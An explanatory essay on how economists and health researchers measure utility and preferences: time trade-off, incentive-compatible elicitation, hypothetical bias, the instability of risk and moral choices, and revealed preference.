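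Time trade-off, the most common way to value health states, measures utility without gambles. The respondent says how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the condition. If she answers seven, the usual calculation gives a utility of 7/10 = 0.7.

This assumes that each year of life is worth as much as the next. If later years count for less, the first seven years contain more than 70% of the value of ten. Bleichrodt and colleagues allowed for this by raising the number of years to a power, which was between 0.65 and 0.86 in their fitted prospect-theory models. The same answer would then give a utility between 0.74 and 0.79.

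For a condition that seems worse than death, interviewers can add years of full health before it begins. Suppose a respondent finds four years in full health as good as ten years in full health followed by ten years with the condition. If u is the condition's utility, then 4 = 10 + 10u, so u = −0.6.

Slovenia's national value set for children's health combines time trade-off with simple choices. It uses the EQ-5D-Y questionnaire, which describes a child's health on five dimensions with three levels each, giving 243 possible states. In an online survey, 1,276 adults each chose one state from each of fifteen pairs. These choices showed how much the problems mattered relative to one another, but didn't place them on the scale from death to full health. Interviewers therefore asked another 210 adults time trade-off questions to place the worst state on that scale.

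The final values start at 1 and subtract an amount for each problem. At the most severe level, the deductions are:

| Dimension | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Pain or discomfort | 0.463 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.380 |
| Usual activities | 0.322 |
| Mobility | 0.305 |
| Self-care | 0.221 |

A child with severe pain and no other problems has a health utility of 1 − 0.463 = 0.537, so ending that pain for ten years would gain 4.63 QALYs. A child with the most severe problems on every dimension has a utility of −0.691, below the 0 assigned to death.

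These deductions are swing weights. They show that going from no pain to severe pain is worse than going from no self-care problems to severe ones, but not that any pain is worse than any self-care problem. The model adds up the deductions, so severe pain lowers the total by the same amount whether or not the child can walk.

The values also depend on who answered. The online sample was representative of Slovenian adults, but the interviewees all came from one region and were mostly young, so the researchers reweighted their answers. Both groups imagined the health of a ten-year-old child. The protocol asks adults because they pay for health care through taxes and because questions about death may be unsuitable for children. Averaging respondents' answers also assumes that the step from death to full health counts equally for everyone, which cannot be confirmed from the utilities alone.

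## What gives people a reason to answer truthfully?

The Slovenian adults who compared imaginary cases of childhood illness had no incentive to think hard rather than guess. Some may have had no settled view on whether severe pain is worse than being unable to walk, and others may not have bothered to apply their view to fifteen pairs of cases. In other surveys, people may have a reason to mislead. For example, a shopper who suspects that her answers will influence a future price has an incentive to say that the product is worth little to her.

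Economists try to discourage careless or strategic answers by attaching consequences to what people say. They call a procedure incentive-compatible if a truthful answer serves the respondent best.

### Selling at a random price

The best-known procedure comes from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, who thought a person's utility function "almost impossible to measure directly". Suppose a woman owns a mug that she values at £6, meaning that she would be equally happy with the mug or with £6. The procedure works like this:

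1. The experimenter explains the rules and says that he will draw a price at random between £0 and £10.
2. The owner states the lowest price she would accept.
3. The experimenter draws the price.
4. If the drawn price is at least as high as her asking price, she sells the mug for the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps it.

Her answer affects whether she sells but not how much she receives. If she asks for £8 and the experimenter draws £7, she keeps a mug worth £6 to her when she could have had £7. If she asks for £4 and he draws £5, she must sell the mug for £5, though she values it at £6. Asking for £6 avoids both mistakes.

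The same reasoning works for any value. Let v be what the mug is worth to her, a her asking price and p the drawn price. If she asks for v, she always ends up with the larger of v and p. If she asks for more, the result changes only when p is at least v but below a, and then she keeps v instead of getting p. If she asks for less, the result changes only when p is at least a but below v, and then she gets p instead of keeping v. So no other asking price can leave her better off than v, and any other price could leave her worse off. She doesn't need to know how likely each price is, and her attitude to risk makes no difference.

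In an ordinary sale she would receive her own asking price, so asking for £8 could earn her an extra £2. Setting the price separately from her answer removes the temptation to ask for more. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes the version for buyers, who state the most they would pay and buy at the drawn price if it doesn't exceed that amount. A Vickrey auction applies the same idea, since the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

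The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. If every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely, an owner who values her mug at £6 and says so ends up with £6.80 worth of mug or money on average. If she overstates her value by a third and asks for £8, she ends up with £6.60 on average, only 20p less.

### Paying for one answer

Measuring a utility function takes many answers, and paying for every one can distort them. Respondents may gamble more freely after winning £50, or choose a safe option to balance a risky one. Experimenters therefore often pay for only one question, picked at random at the end. Since any question could be the one that is paid, respondents have a reason to answer each as if it were the only one.

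In 2018, Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy proved that this method is incentive-compatible as long as the respondent prefers the whole arrangement when one possible draw gives her something she likes better and the others stay the same.

A price list combines simple choices with random payment to find how much someone values an item. The mug's owner might see ten rows, each offering her the mug or a sum of money, from £1 in the first row to £10 in the last. She should keep the mug when offered £5 or less and take the money when offered £7 or more. If the experimenter then carries out her choice in one randomly selected row, she has the same incentives as in the random-price sale, but she doesn't have to name a price.

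In 2002, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury measured attitudes to risk with a list of ten choices. Each row offered a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 0.1 for both lotteries in the first row and rose by 0.1 with each row. The safer lottery pays more on average in the fourth row ($1.76 against $1.60), but the riskier one pays more in the fifth ($1.98 against $1.80). Someone who cares only about the average therefore switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth row, and someone who dislikes risk switches later. The last row offers a certain $2.00 or a certain $3.85, so it also shows whether people are paying attention.

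A list gives a range of possible utility functions. If someone switches at the seventh row, her utility might be the square root of the prize, but many other curves would also fit. The analyst has to assume a general shape for the curve or ask more questions.

### When the prize is a gamble

Random payment can lead people to give the wrong answer when the options are lotteries. Suppose a man would take a sure $2,400 over a 33/34 chance of $2,500 if that were the only question. Now suppose the experimenter has a 0.34 chance of paying for this question, and the man gets nothing otherwise. If he considers the experiment as a whole, he is choosing between a 0.34 chance of $2,400 and a 0.33 chance of $2,500. These are the odds in Allais's second choice, where many people prefer the chance of $2,500. He may therefore choose the gamble even though he would rather have the sure sum.

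Someone who satisfies the independence axiom would never do this, because adding the same chance of nothing to both options would not change which one they prefer. They would also state the true value of a lottery in a random-price sale. But Karni and Safra (1987), in *'Preference Reversal' and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that this kind of experiment can recover certainty equivalents only if preferences are linear in the probabilities, as they are in the expected utility formula. So an analyst who uses the procedure on lotteries has to assume part of the theory that the experiment may be meant to test.

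Karni and Safra showed that preference reversals can occur in someone whose preferences are transitive. Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, list pricing procedures and random payment among the possible causes of reversals. These procedures are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's first participants reversed their preferences over imaginary bets, with no payment.

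The problem also disappears if people consider each question separately and ignore the chance that it won't count. It doesn't arise with the mug, because every draw leaves the owner with either the mug or a known sum, so she only has to prefer more to less.

### When people misunderstand the rules

Respondents may not realise that a truthful answer is best for them. In 2014, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott tested this by giving people a card that the experimenters would buy back for $2. Everyone knew what the card was worth, so the random-price procedure should have produced asking prices of $2. Fewer than one in five people named a price within five cents of $2 on their first attempt.

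Cason and Plott proposed that many people thought they would receive their own asking price, which would give them a reason to ask for more. Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly replicated the results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). An experimenter who used the procedure on a mug could easily mistake confusion about the payment for a strong attachment to the mug.

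Misunderstanding doesn't explain every odd price, though. Sellers usually demand more for a good than buyers will pay, and Cason and Plott suggested that confusion could create this gap. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, a reply to their paper, tested this with a price list designed to identify which participants understood the incentives, and concluded that the gap can occur without confusion.

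More explanation seems the obvious remedy, but it can make answers worse. The best evidence comes from research on beliefs rather than preferences. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. If a student reported q, her chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true chance of red is p, her overall chance of winning works out as:

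1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when q = p, so honesty is best. For a true chance of 0.8, her options include these:

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

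A student who looks at the middle columns may be tempted to report 0.7, which lowers her chance by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. Her overall chance falls by only 1 point.

Many students shifted their reports towards the middle. *Belief Elicitation*, a 2020 working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reports that over 40% of reports were false when students had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of students were truthful throughout. When the researchers withheld the numbers about the incentives, false reports were much less common and no longer leaned towards the middle. A third group learned the numbers gradually, through feedback, and became less truthful as they learned more. Giving students a calculator that worked out the overall chances removed the lean towards the middle, but false reports remained common.

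The researchers also offered the same pairs of lotteries without asking about beliefs. Most participants did not choose the pair with the best overall chance, so confusion about the urns can't be the explanation. They may have wanted a decent chance whichever urn came up, or found the overall chance hard to work out.

The errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition without showing the numbers and confirmed its finding that men were more overconfident than women. The difference disappeared when they showed the numbers.

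The random-price sale also has small penalties for wrong answers, so it may have a similar weakness, but that would need to be tested separately. An experimenter can at least check a procedure on an object of known value, such as the $2 card, before using it on anything else.

### Real and imaginary payments

People usually answer differently when they have to pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay for consumer goods with what they paid when the offer was real. The hypothetical amounts were 21% higher on average, a difference called hypothetical bias. The bias was larger for expensive products, perhaps because people forget their budgets when they don't have to pay.

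The bias was about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred values from hypothetical choices between products than when they asked "What is the most you would pay?" Many researchers had expected the opposite, because choosing between products is more like shopping than naming a price is. Choices may be more consistent than stated prices and still be further from what people would really pay.

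The most recent meta-analysis, *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025), examines whether incentives improve predictions from conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people care about each feature of a product from their choices between versions of it. Across 34 articles with 12,980 participants, giving those choices real consequences improved predictions of what people chose later by 12%. The gain is useful, but it also suggests that hypothetical choices carry much of the same information as real ones.

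The bias seems larger for public goods such as cleaner air. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites estimates that people in such surveys overstate what they would pay by 35% to 200%. Researchers sometimes warn respondents about the bias before they answer, a technique called cheap talk. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga) examines twelve studies of these warnings, only three of which found them clearly effective.

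Payment may not matter much for some questions. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant differences between paid and unpaid answers. Payment could still matter when the stakes are large. When Holt and Laury multiplied their prizes by 20 or more, people became much more cautious if the money was real, but hardly changed if it was imaginary.

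Fitzgerald adds that an experiment comparing two conditions can still need real payment, even when hypothetical and real answers have similar averages. Suppose people say they would pay £4 for a plain packet of coffee and £5 for one with a sustainability label, but really pay £4 and £4.20. A test on the plain packet would find no bias, although the hypothetical answers make the label look five times as valuable as it is. Averages can also hide individual errors that cancel out, which matters to an analyst who wants one person's utility function.

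### What payment cannot do

Payment gives people a reason to report a preference they have, but it can't create a preference they don't have. Suppose the mug's owner can't say whether it is worth £4 or £8 to her. The proof shows that she should ask for its value, but she doesn't know that value. She might think harder because money is at stake, or she might pick a number in that range and stick to it. The students in Ariely's experiment were bidding for products they might really have to buy, and their social security numbers still affected their offers.

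Giving people what they choose also works only when the experimenter can provide it. He can give someone a mug, or make a language model perform the task it chose, but he can't make the nurse's patients less frightened as they die in exchange for part of her salary. If he offered to donate to a hospice instead, her answer would depend on how much good she thinks the donation would do, so it would reveal an instrumental value mixed with her beliefs.

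To value public goods, researchers often ask a yes-or-no question modelled on a referendum, such as whether to clean up a lake if every household must pay £50. In a real referendum, a voter who wants the clean-up at that price has no reason to vote against it. But a survey gives her the same incentive only if she believes the result could affect the decision and that she would have to pay. The health surveys are even harder to improve in this way, because researchers can't subject a volunteer to ten years of severe pain to check her answer.

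## How stable are careful answers, and what can be done when they conflict?

Someone with a settled preference who takes a question seriously should give the same answer next month, and her answers to different questions about the same thing should be consistent. Researchers have tested both predictions most thoroughly for attitudes to risk, which shape the utility curve an analyst draws from a person's choices between gambles.

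### Attitudes to risk

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a day of tests in Basel or Berlin. Across 39 measures, people described how willing they were to take risks, reported risky habits such as smoking and gambling, and completed choice tasks, nearly all for real money. Six months later, 109 of them took the tests again.

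Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. This is a different quantity from a retest correlation, but both studies put the choice tasks last:

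| | Self-descriptions | Reported habits | Choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average correlation with other measures of the same kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average correlation with other measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

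*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives benchmark correlations of 0.8 for a retest, usually after a week or two, and 0.5 for two measures of the same thing. The choice tasks fall far below both, although a retest after six months is more demanding than one after two weeks.

Choice tasks also hardly agree with what people say about themselves. The correlation between the two averaged 0.06 in Basel and Berlin, and in the pooled surveys the correlations between different kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Noise weakens correlations even between measures of the same thing, but agreement was still weak after Frey's team corrected for it, and in the pooled data reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

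So the questions that economists trust most, because people face the consequences, give the least repeatable answers. This may be because people describe themselves using years of memories, and recall much the same ones next time, but have to work out an approach on the spot when a task has unfamiliar rules. Self-descriptions can't simply replace the tasks, though. If the nurse rates her willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10, an analyst still can't tell whether she would choose £400 or a coin toss for £1,000.

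The tasks also rank people differently by how cautious they are. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six paid tasks with 1,507 people. It counted someone as risk seeking if she took more risks than a person who cared only about average winnings. By this standard, nobody was risk seeking in a game of pumping up a balloon before it burst, while 79% were in a game of turning over cards. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

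Fitting prospect theory, which is more flexible, didn't help. The typical participant counted losses 1.64 times as heavily as gains in one lottery task and 1.36 times in another, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card game. An analyst who wants to correct the nurse's standard gamble for loss aversion has to pick one of these numbers. If he keeps the earlier weights for probabilities, her utility for £400 is about 0.5 if he picks 1.64 and about 0.8 if he picks 0.43.

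### Moral and medical judgments

Moral choices look steadier, at least in easy cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the details reshuffled to make the repeats harder to notice.

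Three of the six comparisons were easy, and almost everyone gave the same answer nearly every time. The other three divided people. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years and could work longer hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants picked the first patient 53% of the time. On the three hard comparisons, each person gave their own more common answer 86% to 88% of the time on average.

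The lowest possible score is 50%, so 86% is less consistent than it sounds. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, any two of her answers to the same comparison have about a 24% chance of differing (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10 for their usual choice. They were least consistent when the weights fitted to their other answers made the two patients about equally deserving, as a random utility model predicts.

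Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. Even a perfectly consistent person's models would differ somewhat, because 60 answers can't determine a model exactly. When the researchers simulated respondents who followed one fixed rule throughout, the models agreed on 89% of pairs. People's agreement with themselves across sessions was therefore closer to their agreement with other people than to the level expected from perfect consistency.

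The sample was small and mostly American, the participants had no stake in the outcome, and 30 of the 82 recruits were excluded because they answered too few questions. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But the result is a problem for measuring trade-offs, because close calls reveal how much of one thing a person would give up for another. If everyone would give the kidney to the same patient, we learn little from that choice about how many extra years of life would make up for a longer wait.

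Repeating a question shows only whether one method gives consistent answers. Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998), in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, asked healthy volunteers to value life with the effects of Gaucher's disease, an inherited illness that can cause severe anaemia and chronic bone pain. Each volunteer used one of two randomly assigned computer programs, which differed only in how they searched for the point of indifference. One moved along the scale in steps ("titration"), and the other jumped between high and low values, closing in on the middle ("ping-pong").

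Titration gave average utilities between 0.10 and 0.15 higher, for both the standard gamble and time trade-off. Together with the usual gap between those two methods, this difference could change the utility of the same condition by as much as 0.28. Over ten years that is 2.8 QALYs, more than many treatments could provide.

The volunteers repeated the exercise in the second and third weeks, and the difference persisted. A respondent might therefore consistently report 0.80 with one program when she would have reported 0.68 with the other. Lenert and colleagues suspected that the procedure was creating some of the values it was supposed to measure.

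### Letting people revise

The obvious thing to do with conflicting answers is to show them to the person who gave them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed each student which choices conflicted according to the axioms of expected utility, and let the student change them. On average, the revised choices fitted all but one of the axioms better, and the exception involved a reference point.

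How much this achieves depends on why the students changed their answers. Some may have noticed a real mistake, while others may have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers and given them. Benjamin and colleagues originally described their procedure as a way to "disentangle preferences from mistakes". In the abstract of a revised version, they claim only that it better measures the preferences that should count when judging what is good for someone.

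Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) dealt with part of this problem by asking about the rules first. Participants said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, knowing that a rule they picked might later be used to make a choice for them. The list included transitivity, independence, and rules that contradicted them. Most people picked the standard rules, and few picked the contradictory ones. They then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had picked. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed this out, people were more likely to change the choice than to give up the rule. When they changed the choice, it seems fair to call the original one a mistake, because it broke a rule they still wanted to follow.

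But not everyone accepts the standard. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave students Allais's choices together with written arguments for and against the independence axiom. Most of those who had violated the axiom stood by their answers. Two of the men Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed also stood by their reversals. An analyst who keeps pressing such people until they give in is no longer measuring their preferences.

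A respondent who is willing to change an answer still has to decide which one. The nurse's certainty equivalent implied a utility of 0.5 for £400, and her standard gamble implied 0.7. Withdrawing either answer would make her consistent, so she needs some other reason to choose between them, such as realising that she had started to think of the £400 as already hers.

### Treating the conflict as error

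An analyst could instead assume that the respondent has a preference and that some of her answers don't reflect it. If the errors are random, asking more questions will help. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give it in at least two sessions out of three about 95% of the time. In the risk study, the general factor that Frey and colleagues extracted from people's self-descriptions and reported habits had a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than almost any single measure. But combining several lottery tasks in the same way brought little improvement, and averaging would not remove a bias like the one from Lenert's titration program.

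Some biases may come from the difficulty of the questions. The economist Ryan Oprea (2024) showed people sets of a hundred boxes with money in some of them. For example, ten boxes might hold $25 each and the rest nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other version, which Oprea called a mirror, they received the average amount in the hundred boxes, so the example set always paid $2.50.

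A mirror involves no risk, so people can misvalue it only by getting the sum wrong. Yet they tended to overvalue mirrors with few full boxes and undervalue mirrors with many, just as they do with lotteries. Participants who did this more with mirrors also did it more with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. If so, the prospect-theory correction partly adjusts for arithmetic errors, and the analyst's curve for the nurse may partly reflect them too.

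In 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data and disputed this. Many participants had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Among those who made none, the usual pattern largely vanished for mirrors but remained for lotteries. On this reading, some participants had confused mirrors with lotteries, while those who understood the distinction still treated risk differently.

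The criticism weakens Oprea's main claim, but it doesn't justify the ordinary use of lottery questions. If many participants can misunderstand a carefully explained task, a utility curve fitted to everyone's answers will reflect their confusion as well as their preferences. Dropping everyone who fails a check could also skew the results, since the people who remain may have different attitudes to risk from those who were dropped.

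Calling some answers errors also requires a way to identify them, and how well answers fit a standard model is a poor guide. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, compared ways of measuring how people value delayed gains and losses. People's answers fitted the standard model better when they filled in the amount that made two options equally attractive than when they chose between options, but their choices better predicted whether they smoked and paid off their credit cards.

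### Keeping what no format reverses

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a method that doesn't require the analyst to decide which answer is right. They counted option A as unambiguously better than B only if people never choose B when A is available, however the choice is presented. If people choose A under one presentation and B under another, the analyst draws no conclusion about which is better.

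The player who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot has no unambiguous preference between them. She may still prefer either bet to losing a dollar no matter how she is asked, and the analyst can keep those comparisons.

The comparisons that hold in every format can't form a cycle, even if a person's answers as a whole are inconsistent. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A. Someone choosing from all three could not take B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available, so she would have nothing left to choose.

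The analyst can apply the same caution to the nurse's utilities. Her two answers put the utility of £400 at 0.5 and 0.7. A 0.8 chance of £1,000 beats the sure £400 on either figure, so he can recommend the gamble. A 0.6 chance beats it only if the utility is 0.5, so he can't recommend either option.

This method loses a lot of information because each new question format can remove comparisons but never add any. One badly worded question could erase a preference that a hundred good ones support. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst exclude choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks left for traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. His choice clearly doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. But most cases are less clear, and deciding which choices to exclude requires the judgment that the method was meant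 to avoid.

### Allowing people to be undecided

Some answers conflict because the researcher insisted on a choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why someone might be unable to choose. If a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, she may be indifferent because nothing important is at stake. If it will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers, she may be torn because two things that matter greatly to her conflict. A forced choice hides both states, and her answers may vary from one day to the next.

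Philosophers have a test for telling these states apart. Suppose the nurse can't choose between the hospice and the clinic, and the clinic then adds £50 a year to its offer. If the two jobs were exactly equal for her, even £50 should decide it. If she still can't choose, she was torn, and giving the jobs equal utilities would misdescribe her preferences.

Flanigan and Si simulated respondents who cared about five features of the candidates for some benefit and were sometimes undecided. They made undecided respondents choose in one of three ways: by tossing a coin, by following their most important priority that favoured one candidate over the other, or by picking the candidate most like themselves. A program that treated these answers as true preferences got the weights of the features wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost at most 2.6% of the available utility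 on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases.

The program learned faster when the simulated respondents could report that they were undecided. At one setting, about 25 questions with this option brought it closer to the true weights than 100 forced choices did, even though those forced choices followed exactly the pattern the program assumed. Asking respondents whether they were indifferent or torn made almost no further difference.

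A small example shows why "undecided" is so informative. Suppose the nurse cares only about patients and family, and gives patients a weight of w and family a weight of 1 − w. The hospice is better by 0.6 for patients and the clinic is better by 0.4 for family, so the hospice's overall advantage is:

0.6w − 0.4(1 − w) = w − 0.4

If she has to choose and picks the hospice, the analyst learns only that w is above 0.4. If she may also say "undecided" when neither job is ahead by more than 0.1, that answer would put w between 0.3 and 0.5, and choosing the hospice would put it above 0.5. Each answer narrows the range more than a forced choice does.

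Real people may report their indecision less accurately than simulated ones. Flanigan and Si assume that respondents report it accurately, but acknowledge that some might use it to avoid the effort of thinking. An "undecided" answer indicates that the respondent's values don't settle the case. Someone still has to get the kidney, so the designer of the allocation rule needs another way to choose, such as a lottery or a vote.

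Flanigan and Si also show that some apparent inconsistency comes from asking about one case at a time. Suppose a respondent faces three identical pairs, each with a younger and an older patient. She gives the kidney to the younger patient in two pairs and to the older patient in the third, because she doesn't want either group shut out. Her answers conflict if they are scored as separate questions. Her view about how to share out kidneys is steady, but it concerns the whole set of decisions, so she can't express it in any single comparison.

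### Asking what a better-informed self would want

All these methods use the answers a person gives with her present knowledge. Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what she would want if she could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences of each of her options. This suggests settling conflicts between her answers in favour of the one she would still give if she were better informed.

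The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) refined the idea. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual, uninformed self to want, and the answer is clear fluids. He asks about the uninformed self because full information changes a person's needs. A fully informed nurse would already know what the work at the hospice was like and wouldn't need a trial week there, but she might well want her uninformed self to have one.

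In cases like Lonnie's, the account adds little to the distinction between terminal and instrumental values. He wants to feel better and has a false belief about milk, and an interviewer could find this out by asking what the milk is for. The account is more useful when a person needs information about what an outcome would be like. The nurse can get some of this information by working a few hospice shifts or talking to people who left.

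David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that one person could have full information, which would require her to appreciate every life open to her and then compare them. Some experiences change the person who has them. Someone who has known great luxury may no longer be able to feel what a simple life is like for a person who has known nothing else, and she might rank the two differently if she had tried them in the other order. There may then be several fully informed versions of the nurse who disagree.

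Nobody can interview any of them, either. The analyst has to predict what the informed nurse would say, and he can easily predict what he himself would want instead. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition" has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, so it would have to work out answers that no living person can confirm.

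### Is there a true preference underneath?

Correcting a person's errors and imagining her better informed both suggest that she has a true preference which her answers distort. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) deny that economists have good reason to believe this. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist studies the shell, subtracts its effects, and claims to have recovered what the agent inside wants. They call this preference purification, following Hausman.

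They object that nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its preferences, or why these would satisfy the axioms. They consider a diner in a cafeteria who takes whichever dessert is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect knowledge of the food, flawless reasoning and complete self-control, he might still want the cake more when it is at the front. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, so removing his errors doesn't reveal which dessert he truly prefers. If the context affects what he wants, and not just how well he gets it, there may be no context-free preference to find.

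They apply this to the correction that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed for the standard gamble. Removing the nurse's loss aversion assumes that her inner agent doesn't mind losses more than it enjoys equal gains. We can't establish this from her answers, because they are what the correction alters.

Hausman (2016) replied that an economist can purify preferences without believing in an inner agent. If a shopper buys a coat because she wrongly thinks it's wool, we can ask what she would have bought had she known it wasn't. This is an ordinary question about what she would do in different circumstances. Bernheim (2016) likewise accepts that people may construct their preferences as they choose. He counts a choice as mistaken when the person misunderstood the options, as the visitor to London did, and this doesn't require a theory of what she wanted all along.

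These replies work well for the coat, the street and Lonnie's milk, where the person got a fact wrong. They don't help with the nurse who knows all the facts and still wants better odds when she thinks of the £400 as hers. An analyst needs a standard that she may not share to say which of her two answers is the mistake.

Researchers could make some progress without settling whether inner agents exist. If groups that started with different methods saw the conflicts in their own answers, revised them and arrived at the same utilities, those utilities would be worth using whether people had discovered or constructed them. Benjamin's students became more self-consistent, but that could happen even if each group settled on different numbers. Lenert's volunteers repeated the task but never saw how the other program would have changed their answers, and the two groups were as far apart in the third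 week as before.

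## Can values be inferred from behaviour instead?

An analyst who distrusts the nurse's answers could watch what she does instead. Economists have pursued this idea since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that did not mention utility. Economists at the time widely believed that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson wanted to rely only on observable choices (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

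### What purchases show

Samuelson's rule concerns pairs of purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she shouldn't buy the other at prices where she could still afford the first. Suppose a shopper with £10 a week breaks this rule:

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | £8 |
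| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had £2 left for more food. If more food is always better for her, she must prefer the basket she bought. The same reasoning for week 2 gives the opposite preference, so no utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both purchases. The test assumes that her tastes stayed the same, but they may have changed for a good reason, such as having guests in week 2 who love bread.

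Three baskets can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict, so Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of purchases in 1950. Basket A is "revealed preferred" to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. He proved that a utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit all her purchases if and only if she never buys a basket when one revealed preferred to it would have cost strictly less.

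A second shopper passes this test. At the week 1 prices she buys 6 loaves and 2 cheeses, and at the week 2 prices she buys 2 loaves and 6 cheeses. Each time the other basket would have cost £14, which she didn't have. If b is the number of loaves and c the number of cheeses, one utility function that fits is the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c. In week 1 she can only afford baskets where b + 2c is at most 10, so none of them scores above 10, and hers scores exactly 10. Week 2 works the same way.

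But another function, the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c + 1, fits her purchases too. The original function gives both her baskets a score of 10, while the new one gives them 10 and 11. We can't tell from her purchases whether she is indifferent between the baskets or prefers the one with more cheese, because she never had to choose between them.

Some differences in taste would not show up in any number of purchases. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites Afriat's result that economists using purchase data can always assume that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. Suppose one shopper cares only about the size of her larger pile, whether of loaves or cheeses, and another cares only about the total number of items. Both spend everything on whichever food is cheaper. But if a friend offered them either six loaves or five loaves and five cheeses, the first would take the six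 loaves and the second would take the mixture.

### Choices depend on beliefs

Someone who drinks poison because she believes it is water does not prefer poison, so an observer must know her beliefs to infer her preferences from her choices. Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders confused a reasonable demand for testable theories with a ban on mentioning mental states.

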